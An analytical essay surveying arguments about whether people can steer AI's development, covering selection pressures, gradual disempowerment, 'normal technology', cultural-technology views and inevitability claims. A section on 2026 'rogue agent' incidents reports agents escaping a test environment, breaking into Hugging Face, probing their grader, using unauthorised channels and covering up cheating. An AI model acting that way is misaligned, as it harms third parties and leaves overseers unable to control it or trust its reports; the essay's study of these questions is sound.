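The three conditions come from the biologist Richard Lewontin and are easy to satisfy. Hendrycks points out that web browsers evolved too. Makers copied successful features from each other, and Internet Explorer died out after it became slow, insecure and incompatible with many websites. But users did the selecting, and they left Internet Explorer because they wanted a browser that worked. So a technology can evolve in this broad sense even if its course depends on what people want.

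The mathematics leads to the same conclusion. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. When copies are faithful, it reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies that each individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. Suppose that half of all AI agents follow the rule "never break the law" (*z* = 0) and half follow the rule "don't get caught" (*z* = 1), a contrast that Hendrycks uses himself. If companies make two copies of each unscrupulous agent for every copy of a law-abiding one, the average number of copies is 1.5, the covariance is 0.25, and the share of unscrupulous agents rises by one sixth, from a half to two thirds. If strict inspectors make the law-abiding agents twice as popular instead, the share falls to a third. The equation is the same in both cases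 and applies equally to a dog breeder who keeps the gentlest puppies.

So the argument depends on who or what does the selecting. Hendrycks thinks competition will, and he supports this with the history of the field. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could inspect. Researchers later moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform better but are much harder to understand. He writes that "we have voluntarily given up this control" because of the competition to build the most impressive models. The trend is real, but "voluntarily" implies a choice, which doesn't fit something that nobody could have prevented. He also imagines a war in which commanders expect certain defeat if they keep control of their weapons, and a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they hand more decisions to AI. They might knowingly accept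 that risk.

Hendrycks acknowledges that "unprecedented" global coordination could prevent the competitive struggle and so "thwart natural selection". He asks governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, where deaths in the United States fell by 95 per cent in twenty years. He also finds it alarming that some technologists regard a takeover by AI as natural or inevitable. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, repeats the evolutionary argument and predicts that "we", meaning people, "will build an ecosystem of competing AIs".

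Hendrycks's argument also supports a conditional warning without its premise about competition. If people let competition alone decide which AI systems spread, selfish systems will tend to win. This warning is less drastic than Yudkowsky and Soares's, and the risk it describes comes in degrees, since a moderately effective regulator would reduce the competitive pressure without removing it. It also depends on a very wide definition of selfishness. Hendrycks often counts an AI as selfish when it automates a task and leaves a person jobless, even though it intends nothing. By that definition, a spreadsheet that replaced a bookkeeper was selfish, and many such systems could spread without endangering anyone's life. The catastrophe requires selfish systems that also deceive people and seek power. Hendrycks argues that selection would favour those traits too, but his arguments for this are weaker,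 because buyers and courts have strong reasons to get rid of a product that deceives them when they can detect the deception.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe in which no AI system has to rebel. They think that even AI systems that do what their owners ask could leave humanity powerless:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, largely because they depend on human work and thought.
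2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role.
3. Companies, governments and individuals will make the substitution, and competition will displace those who refuse. **(Steering claim)**
4. Institutions that depend less on people will respond less to what people want.
5. People will be unable to use one institution to correct another, or to reverse the change by protest. **(Steering claim)**
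6. Therefore people will permanently lose their influence, and may in the end be unable to meet even their basic needs.

The first premise is the most original part of the argument. People influence institutions deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people matters more. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Companies therefore need people as customers and staff. States need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a government that mistreats its people too badly risks a revolt by its army.

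Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, as evidence for what happens when dependence on people ends. A government that does not tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them. This is good evidence that dependence matters, but Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the outcome depends partly on the institutions people set up beforehand.

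People pursue their own goals at every stage of the scenario. A manager wants lower costs, a minister wants an efficient administration, and a lonely person wants a patient companion. Kulveit and colleagues say that the process needs no deliberate action by AI systems, only "individuals and institutions following their local incentives". They therefore reach the claim that AI develops independently of human wants as a conclusion, by describing how a technology that somebody wanted at each step could end up serving almost nobody. They cite Dafoe's work on competition as a source of determinism, and their reasoning also resembles Hughes's account of technological momentum, in which people gradually lose the control they had at the start.

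Removing the two marked premises weakens this argument more than it weakened Yudkowsky and Soares's. The remaining claim is that people who make their institutions independent of themselves will lose an important protection. That claim matters, but it falls far short of showing a permanent, global loss of power, because people could notice the lost protection and respond. In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, a superhuman system might take the world by surprise, and only one developer would need to succeed in building it. The gradual scenario takes place in public, probably over many years, and needs the cooperation of employers, officials, voters and police, any of whom might refuse.

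Kulveit and colleagues expected this objection and offered reasons why resistance might fail. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays an income to people who have lost their jobs, it protects them from poverty but makes them rely on a government that no longer needs them. Growth might hide the problem for a long time, since people could become richer while their share of economic power shrank. A state with AI surveillance and automated forces could also predict unrest and suppress it.

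The last of these reasons applies only after automation. Until a government has automated police, it needs human officers, who may refuse orders. Workers who can still bring a company to a halt can strike against their replacement. The other reasons apply earlier, but they make resistance harder rather than impossible. A national law can bind all the companies in a country, so that none loses business to a less scrupulous domestic rival. Competition between countries is a more serious obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some states limit AI, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

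They do not claim that the outcome is certain. They believe "it is currently possible to intervene", and they propose compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation, and faster democratic procedures. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because every limit gives up some profit and so gives somebody a reason to evade it, and they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the whole process. They think people can steer AI now, but may not do so and might later lose the ability.

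### Resistance and the "social singularity"

The philosopher Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objected in August 2026 that such scenarios give society too small a role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many lesser harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both are essentially deterministic. They include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it down, and they depict a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

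Jedlička proposes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. The first is interpretation, since people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its measurable effects. In a bank run, for example, a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Beliefs about AI can likewise lead to organised action. Jedlička recalls the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to spoil training data, and Hollywood writers' demands for rules on AI. The workers whom AI threatens now are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

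Other mechanisms concern institutions. An early decision can set a course that is hard to change later, as when Britain settled a dispute between railway companies over track width with the Gauge Act of 1846. Institutions also differ between countries. The European Union has stronger worker protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party controls its companies more tightly, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would happen everywhere at once and in the same form.

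He also draws on psychology to suggest that people may grow attached to AI companions and defend them, or may resent systems that seem to limit their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income or affections depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost out because of it.

Jedlička uses the new term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI rather than its arrival. If people became convinced that machines were about to surpass them, they might restrict AI research and prevent that from happening. On this account, a book such as Yudkowsky and Soares's could help determine whether its own forecast comes true.

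This is a strong objection to any claim that gradual disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but a weaker one to the claim that it could happen. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and the mills kept their machines. Attachment to AI companions would contribute to disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues do briefly discuss strikes, boycotts and revolution, so the dispute is about how strong resistance would be and whether it would come in time, which neither side has measured.

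Jedlička uses history to suggest possibilities and does not offer a predictive model. He leaves it to later work to specify when each mechanism would be decisive. He accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt interrupted them, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, found determinism on every side of the debate about AI risk. They examined one text from each of three groups. MIRI's *The Problem* represents those who fear extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The third is a statement of research philosophy (2022) by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on present harms to marginalised communities.

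They used discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text presents its subject. For each text, they asked what future society it describes, who wins and loses in it, how AI fits into the history of science, and whether people can influence AI's development. They concluded that all three groups treat the future as fixed unless people adopt that group's remedy. MIRI foresees catastrophe without a global halt, Andreessen sees free markets as the only way to prosperity, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities gain power over research.

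A warning that AI will cause a catastrophe unless people act does not assume that nobody can steer it. An engineer who says that a dam will burst unless somebody repairs it believes that repairs could save it. Oldenburg and Papyshev report that MIRI sees a narrow window for action, and that DAIR regards refusing to build a harmful system as a legitimate choice, which is close to the opposite of claiming that nobody steers AI. DAIR also blames the direction of AI on particular people and institutions with power and money. Even Andreessen attacks regulators as obstacles, which he would have no reason to do if they could not slow anything down. These passages are probably the best reply available to the charge of determinism, and they come from the texts under examination. Bostrom, whom Oldenburg and Papyshev count among those who regard artificial general intelligence as unavoidable, also attaches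 a condition to his conjecture.

Three texts are also a small sample. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their analysis a snapshot and do not claim to cover every position on AI governance. They set out to investigate how the groups "construct AI's future as inevitable", so their question already contains part of the answer. They also find similar assumptions in the policies of the European Union and five countries, but say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers and leave that to future interviews.

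Oldenburg and Papyshev argue more convincingly that each group presents the choice as one between its own remedy and disaster. Someone who believes that only a worldwide halt can save humanity may overlook smaller measures that would help. The two prefer what they call pragmatic governance, in which officials record the harm that AI systems actually do, try out rules on a small scale and revise them. They compare this with nuclear power, where American regulators updated their rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They concede that the comparison may fail, because MIRI expects the decisive AI accident to leave nobody able to learn from it. That disagreement is about what a superhuman system would do once built, and both sides can agree that humans decide whether to build it.

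## Whether "AI is only a tool" makes the same assumption

Some critics argue that warnings of catastrophe assume AI develops independently of human goals, work and wants. They say the opposite view, that AI is only a tool, makes the same assumption. They argue that people who hold this view treat AI's development as something that simply happens, and think human purposes come in only when somebody uses the finished product.

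Whether the charge is fair depends on what "tool" means. People who use the word to dismiss fears about AI usually mean something different by it from either Karnofsky or Clark. Many mean that AI is neutral and only its use matters. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mean that people can and should keep control of it. Some social scientists and humanities scholars say that AI consists of human culture and labour, and so has no purposes of its own.

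### "It matters how you use it"

Instrumentalism is the view that AI is neutral, usually expressed as "AI is just a tool, and it matters how you use it." In *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, Elavsky (2025), whose doctoral research is about how software tools are made, applies this slogan to cars. Seat belts save lives whether or not the driver is skilled. Careful drivers still burn petrol, and American cities became hard to walk around once people designed them for cars. Better driving lessons would solve neither problem. Elavsky points out that even a hammer requires people to fell trees and dig up ore, and laws to protect those workers. He thinks the slogan appeals to people because it suggests an easy remedy, teaching everyone to use the tool properly.

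This is why critics say that instrumentalism takes the development path for granted. Before anyone used the system, somebody decided what it would do, which data to train it on and whom to sell it to. Feenberg's table lists instrumentalism among the views on which people control technology, but in instrumentalism that control is over how technology is used.

Ignoring the development path is different from believing that nobody sets it. Someone can consider a language model neutral and still know that executives at OpenAI decided to build it. Instrumentalists come closer to the independence claim when they conclude that governments should regulate how people use AI but not how it is developed. That conclusion would make sense if design had no effect on harm, but the seat belt is a counterexample. It would also make sense if nobody could change what developers do, which is the steering claim.

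Kaimar Karu, a former Estonian minister for information technology, reasons in this second way. In *AI risks are real, but they're not what you think*, he compares AI agents to hammers. If a hammer falls off scaffolding onto somebody's head, nobody says "the hammer did it", because a person left it there. He then says that new rules on development would have little effect, since developers could carry on in secret and rival states would cheat. So at least one person who says that AI is just software relies on a version of the steering claim. But he thinks human goals would keep development going, because people have enough interest in it and governments want to improve their standing. He also gives no evidence that developers could hide. Data centres as large as those of the leading laboratories are hard to conceal, though smaller projects might escape notice.

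Instrumentalists have a better reason for concentrating on use. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their writing, summarises a 2024 essay by comparing trying to make an AI model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A charity and a fraudster may both ask for a polite email requesting money, and the model cannot distinguish between them. This is a strong argument against relying on design alone, but it doesn't make design neutral, just as seat belts reduce deaths even though they can't prevent reckless driving.

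### "AI as Normal Technology"

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should control. They reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI itself determines its future. They call AI "normal" to oppose both utopian and dystopian visions, which tend to treat it as a separate species. The word does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

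They also expect AI to change society over decades, because after a method is invented, other people have to turn it into products and firms have to reorganise their work around those products. They compare AI with the electric motor. Factory owners who merely replaced steam with electric power gained little, and the large gains came after they redesigned their factories. On this account, managers, workers and regulators largely set the pace at which AI takes effect, which is close to the opposite of the independence claim.

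The view that AI is normal technology could also be called deterministic, because it seems to predict that AI will follow the course of electricity whatever anyone does. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Some of their forecasts do sound deterministic, such as the one in the title of their June 2026 essay, "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't". But a forecast that employers will keep their engineers doesn't imply that employers can't dismiss them. The forecast depends on people behaving roughly as they did with earlier technologies, and they could behave differently.

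The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects would not make AI normal, because effects that arrive gradually at first may still be unlike anything that earlier technologies caused. That is correct, and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes such a slow catastrophe. But the LessWrong essay also says it is more important than ever that the United States and the West keep control over the direction of AI. It disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how dangerous AI is, but both sides assume that somebody can steer it.

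A more serious objection is that people may give up the control they have. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that chief executives could hand their decisions, including strategy, to quite narrow tools. In the Harvard Magazine interview *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, predicts large numbers of agents that nobody controls or answers for. He recommends thinking of them as "something like a new species", the picture that Narayanan and Kapoor set out to oppose. The interviewer asked whether coexisting with agents is a choice, since people build them. Joseph replied that competition pushes companies to develop AI too fast for safety, and that training a model is often more like "steering the growth of an organism" than construction.

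Neither of Joseph's reasons makes AI independent of people. Competitors pursue their own goals, and a gardener who cannot design a rose still decides which ones to plant. He is more persuasive about how hard it would be to shut down a runaway agent. Somebody, he says, would have to trace the harm to an agent, find the hardware and the person responsible, and have the power to switch that hardware off. Some of the machines might be in countries that refuse to help. Governments could prepare, for instance by requiring data centres to record who rents their computers, but they would have to do so before the agents spread.

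Narayanan and Kapoor published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* in September 2026, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their tests. They say that known methods would have prevented the best-known incident. As agents become more capable, they expect people to be able to control them only if companies and governments invest enough in research on control, usable tools based on that research, and changes inside companies so that staff use the tools. They are "cautiously optimistic" that this can work, and they want standards for how AI companies govern themselves. Their claim that people can control AI is now explicitly a claim about what people could do with enough money and attention. It contradicts the steering claim as firmly as before, but it is less reassuring to anyone who took "normal" to mean safe.

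### AI as human culture

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as something that people can control, while other writers argue that it is not separate from people at all. In a *Science* article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compared language models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They wrote that somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, whose letters the model learned from, and with the workers who rated its answers. Cosma Shalizi (2025), a statistician and one of the four co-authors, defined a cultural technology on his website as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another, as printing and sound recording did.

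Farrell and his colleagues compare language models with markets because both compress information. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers know about a product, but leaves most of it out. A language model summarises a huge amount of text, also losing information, and lets people rearrange it, for example by turning plain sentences into flowery ones. Farrell and his colleagues think people mistake markets and language models for agents because large systems are hard to think about and people have always used characters from stories to help them think. They call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

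Not everyone who dismisses fears of superintelligence takes the path of AI development as given. Farrell and colleagues are another example. They complain that commentators in the technology industry see only a battle between machines and humans and ignore "the many different possible paths" that progress might take. They recall that editors, libel laws, deposit insurance and other institutions limited the harm that print and markets did. People had to work for these institutions and keep revising them.

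But the comparison with markets doesn't prove that people are in control. Before 2008, central banks reduced the economy to a few key figures, which looked stable while trouble was building up in housing. Nobody intended the crisis that followed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), Farrell and Shalizi write that markets and bureaucracies have no intentions, yet regularly operate without regard to what individuals want and sometimes work against it. A technology can therefore consist entirely of human activity and still develop in a way that none of the participants chose. The cultural view is incompatible with the work claim, but it leaves open how far people can steer AI and whose wants it will serve.

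Agents are the obvious difficulty for the view that AI is only a tool. The *Science* article said that language models were no more like intelligent agents than library card catalogues were, but unlike a card catalogue, an AI agent can break into other computer systems. The article allowed that more agent-like systems might come one day, but said that enlarging the existing models would not produce them. Farrell and Shalizi repeated in May 2026 that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They can point out that the model inside an agent still only produces text, which is true but doesn't predict what will happen once other software acts on that text. Developers now also reward models for completing tasks, and a model trained this way may learn methods that no author in its training data described.

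Dominik Schlienger, who works on music and technology at the University of the Arts Helsinki, makes the boldest version of the argument in *The Fallacy of Autonomous AI* (2025). He compares the computer's relation to the brain with the hammer's relation to the hand. A musician's instrument extends the body, and he thinks a machine extends human thought in a similar way, even when no hand is moving it. Computers run on code, which is a kind of writing, and people wrote it. He concludes that an autonomous thinking machine is logically impossible, and that anyone who announces one is hiding the person whose intentions it carries out.

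Schlienger considers the objection that this applies only to simple programs, made of instructions such as "if the user clicks here, open the file". He answers that complex meanings in ordinary language also arise from many simple contrasts, and that nobody thinks linguistics applies only to simple sentences. This reply shows that complexity alone makes no difference, but it does not address training, which produces rules that nobody wrote. He also says that humans have written every line of software, which is no longer true, since companies sell agents that write programs. And even if all meaning in a computer comes from people, they may not control what it does. Schlienger borrows the philosopher Jacques Derrida's idea that a text keeps working after its author has gone, in settings the author never imagined, and if code is writing, this applies to code too.

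He blames AI's dangers on careless human thinking and rejects the determinist view that they come from the technology itself. His argument therefore does not need to assume that AI develops independently of people, and he wrote it partly to refute that claim.

### Bender on the term "artificial intelligence"

The linguist Emily Bender goes further and questions whether AI is a single thing that could develop at all. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she says the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project because he needed a label that would cover several different problems and appeal to a funder. People now apply it to programs that predict the shape of proteins, play chess, match photographs of faces or produce text. Bender thinks grouping these programs together helps companies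 sell them, because a single thing that did all of this would look like a mind that can learn anything. The fluency of chatbots then lends credibility to unrelated products, such as software that supposedly recognises criminals by their faces.

Bender argues that the belief that AI is inevitable is part of the sales pitch. She names the people whose goals and work it hides, including company owners who accumulate power and poorly paid workers who label data. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* (Rani and Williams, 2026) likewise calls autonomous intelligence a "convenient fiction" that conceals human labour. Bender also gives the example of Albania, whose prime minister announced in September 2025 that a chatbot called Diella would be a cabinet minister and decide on public contracts. If the decisions require judgement, Bender argues, the elected officials who gave the chatbot this authority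 are avoiding a duty.

Her claim about the word is convincing for proteins and faces, which have little to do with each other, but less convincing for language models. She writes that the various systems are all purpose-built, but a single language model does many unrelated jobs, which was also a difficulty for Drexler. Bender would answer that companies infer these general abilities from a limited set of tests, without a theory of how the model produces the right answers. That is a reason to doubt how reliable the abilities are, but people do use one model for all these jobs. A development path also doesn't need a single technology. "Transport" covers bicycles and aeroplanes, and we can still ask who decided that a country should build motorways instead of railways. Bender asks this kind of question about AI throughout the article.

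The charge that all dismissals of AI share one premise is false. Narayanan and Kapoor, Farrell and his co-authors, Schlienger and Bender all play down the prospect of an independent superhuman machine and insist that people determine what AI becomes. If they don't count as dismissing AI, because they take its social effects very seriously, then the charge applies only to instrumentalists who, like Karu, think that regulating development is futile.

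### The quarrel over "rogue agents"

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. Agents running on these models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. People disagreed about how to describe this. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reported that the agent "ran amok". Another Scientific American article objected that "rogue" suggests rebellion or malice, and quoted the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who said nothing had run amok. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) called the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines.

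The disagreement is partly about what "rogue" means. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) defends the word on the grounds that the agents reached Hugging Face's network without any human knowing or approving. The agents meet that modest definition. They were not rogue if the word means that a system has escaped for good, because, as the same commentary notes, the models kept running on OpenAI's own computers. There is also little evidence that they were rogue in the sense of having a will of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the agents were trying to find out how the test was grading them, an aim that makes sense only inside a test that OpenAI had set.

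A single sentence in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports both descriptions. The models were "operating under reduced safeguards" because of how people had set up the test. They also took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", such as communicating through unauthorised channels and exploiting weaknesses in shared systems. Human carelessness can make such actions possible without changing the fact that the models took them.

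Karu nevertheless insists that there are no rogue agents, only software with insufficiently detailed instructions "carrying out the commands they have been given". This fits the Hugging Face case badly, because Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is sceptical that the agents acted of their own volition, still reports that they violated instructions and covered up their cheating. Karu's illustration is more accurate than his summary. Someone who throws a ball for a Labrador can expect it to go round a child and bring back that one ball. An agent might knock the child over, or collect every ball for miles because its owner seems to like balls. The owner can be to blame for sending out such an agent without having told it to do any of that.

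The word "autonomous" causes similar confusion. According to an article on AIhub, engineers use it for a system that operates without a prompt at each step, while moral philosophers use it for a rational being that acts on principles it has thought about and accepted. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were autonomous in the engineer's sense. According to the article, a company that attributes a failure to its system's autonomy distracts attention from the people who trained the system and set its permissions.

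The most detailed account of agents as badly arranged software is *a bad tool always blames the workman* (Davies, 2026), which compares an agent to a macro, a recorded sequence of commands that office workers use to automate repetitive tasks. Davies imagines a macro that emails a friend to ask for help with a piece of code. If the friend sends code back, the macro runs it without anyone checking it. If the code fails, the macro sends the friend the error message and tries again, and if the friend runs out of ideas, it emails somebody else. Davies says that replacing the friends with a chatbot turns the macro into an AI agent. He thinks the fault in the recent incidents was that the software went through this loop too many times without returning to a person who could supply the missing context, and that anyone who repeatedly feeds an unpredictable system its own output should expect surprises.

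Davies mocks the laboratories for treating the incidents mainly as failures of alignment. He compares this to assuring the IT department that the macro will be fine once its user finds friends who don't play practical jokes. But his example also shows why alignment matters. With the same macro, a sensible friend might send back a working chart, while a reckless one might send back a program that breaks into another company's computers. Davies admits that the real problem is harder than his version, because the whole world has no IT department and a complete ban on agents would sacrifice much more than a ban on his macro.

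Narayanan and Kapoor also agree partly with each side. They report that people who work on AI safety mostly saw the incidents as an alignment crisis that will get worse as agents learn to conceal their reasoning, while cybersecurity specialists saw companies neglecting basic precautions. They agree with the specialists that OpenAI had not protected its systems adequately, but deny that thirty-year-old security methods would be enough for future agents. They also want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

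All of these descriptions concern system autonomy. "Rogue" may be a fair word for an agent that breaks into another company without permission, but it doesn't indicate who decided to build the agent. People who reject the word don't necessarily think the risk is small. Techdirt's article also reported researchers' calls to slow AI down, and *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay by Archer (2026) with Nobel Suhendra, is subtitled "But they still pose risks."

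## The argument that full automation is inevitable

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the three founders of the start-up Mechanize, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that agents able to replace human workers will arrive whatever anyone decides. Most people in the quarrel over rogue agents assumed that OpenAI could have built or tested its agents differently, but the founders think such choices make little difference in the long run. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

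Mechanize's stated aim is to automate the whole economy, and it makes simulated work tasks on which AI laboratories can train agents. Its founders therefore stand to profit from what they predict. That doesn't refute their argument, which runs as follows:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so technologies appear in a certain order.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, the next one follows quickly, and several people often make it independently.
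3. Societies with no contact arrive at the same basic technologies, because a problem often has only one efficient solution.
4. Attempts to prevent a technology fail when it gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming advantage.
5. AI that replaces workers will give such an advantage, so somebody will build it.

This is the plainest recent statement of the independence claim, but it covers only part of it. Barnett and colleagues assert the steering claim, and only about the direction of development. They accept that people can delay a technology, and they invite their readers to help speed this one up. Their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers, so they don't think AI develops without human work. They also think its development responds to what at least some people want, because they expect people to build these agents for their usefulness.

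### Inventions that arrive together

Nobody could have made a telescope before people learned to grind lenses, but somebody still had to want one. Inventions that don't build on each other can also come in either order. If two independent lines of research each contain five inventions that must come in a fixed order, the ten inventions can appear in 252 different orders.

In *Technocalvinism*, his reply to the Mechanize essay, the entrepreneur Luke Drago remarks that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. He thinks programmers could likewise develop defences against computer attacks before anyone develops the attacks. Allan Dafoe, who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, similarly said in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that carriage makers could have invented the seat belt before anyone had a car.

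Barnett and colleagues support the second step with cases of different people inventing the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium with an electric current. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such cases were the rule in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

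A little probability shows what these coincidences prove. Suppose that *N* teams are looking for the same thing and each has a chance *p* of finding it in a given year. The chance that at least one team succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of twenty teams independently has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent, and two or more will probably succeed in the same year. With only two teams, the chance of at least one success falls to 19 per cent, and with no teams it is zero. Simultaneous discovery is therefore good evidence that the invention of the telephone did not depend on Bell, but it is not evidence that the telephone would have appeared if nobody had been looking.

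In these cases people had strong reasons to look. Backers were paying both Bell and Gray to find a way to send several telegraph messages along one wire. Whittle was an air force officer and von Ohain worked for an aircraft manufacturer, and both their countries were rearming. Drago finds it unsurprising that clever people who see the same new technology think of the same next step. The sample of coincidences is also biased, because inventions that nobody tried to make leave no record.

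The case for a fixed timetable is stronger in AI than it was for telephones. Dafoe points out that researchers had the basic method for training neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, long before computing was cheap enough to make it very useful. Once computing became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody would probably have made the important discoveries before long. Barnett and colleagues estimate from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed in about 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

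Nvidia's revenue comes from customers who chose to buy its chips. The short gap of two years shows that people soon found a use for the chips they had bought, but not that they had to buy them. Drago also points to other choices. Google published the design behind modern language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Donors promised OpenAI a billion dollars when it was a non-profit that offered them no return. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago concludes that such decisions brought general AI decades closer. If Dafoe is right about cheap computing, "decades" is probably an exaggeration, but even a difference of a few years would mean that particular people had changed the pace.

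### The Aztecs and the wheel

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed apart from his own for more than ten thousand years. Barnett and colleagues list features that the Aztecs and the Spanish nevertheless shared, including irrigated fields, cities on a grid, currency, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and professional armies. They compare this with the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, which evolved separately but both have a lens, an iris and a retina. Drago replies that eyes also differ between species, since humans have two and spiders have eight.

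Drago has a better answer in the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues include among the things that distant civilisations invented independently. People in Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but built no carts. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, and walked on them. Some historians explain the absence of carts by the lack of animals that could pull them. Drago disagrees, because people can push handcarts and wheelbarrows, and because the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

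If the historians are right, that supports Barnett and colleagues' argument a little, since the Aztecs would have done what was efficient where they lived. But it also makes the theory less useful for forecasting, because the theory would predict only that people adopt the technologies that suit their circumstances, and the circumstances of AI include laws, wages and public opinion.

Broad similarities also leave out much of what people care about. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had professional armies, but the Spanish also had steel, horses and ships that could cross an ocean. With the help of local allies and smallpox, they conquered the Aztecs within two years. Someone in Mexico who correctly predicted that all large societies develop armies would still have known very little about the coming conquest.

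The timing of inventions is even less fixed. In the second century BC, Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for calculating the positions of the sun and moon, and according to Drago nobody made anything as complex again until the fourteenth century AD. The Romans made a durable concrete that engineers have only recently worked out how to reproduce. Chinese printers used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had less effect in China than in Europe, partly because printing Chinese required thousands of characters rather than a few dozen letters.

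A determinist can answer that societies all adopted these technologies eventually. Concrete came back into use, Mexico City is full of cars, and computers now print Chinese as easily as English. Drago calls this argument unfalsifiable, and like Bostrom's completion conjecture, it sets no date. Societies may well converge on the same technologies over thousands of years. But a delay of three centuries, short on that scale, would mean full automation came too late for everybody now alive and for their grandchildren.

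### Technologies that people refused

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have stopped some technologies. Regulation nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, and nobody is known to have cloned a human being. They reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar price. They consider nuclear weapons the proper test, because nothing else is nearly as powerful, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. They concede that cloning looks like a genuine counterexample. But a country that cloned people would wait many decades for any benefit, so they think one generation of restraint is weak evidence that people can stop a technology.

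Drago observes that the essay's claim becomes narrower. At first, the claim is that technologies emerge "almost spontaneously" once the conditions are right. Later, it is that only those with a decisive advantage are sure to emerge. The narrower claim is more plausible, but it makes the conclusion about AI depend on how large AI's advantage is and how soon it comes. The coincidences and the Aztecs therefore now give little support to that conclusion.

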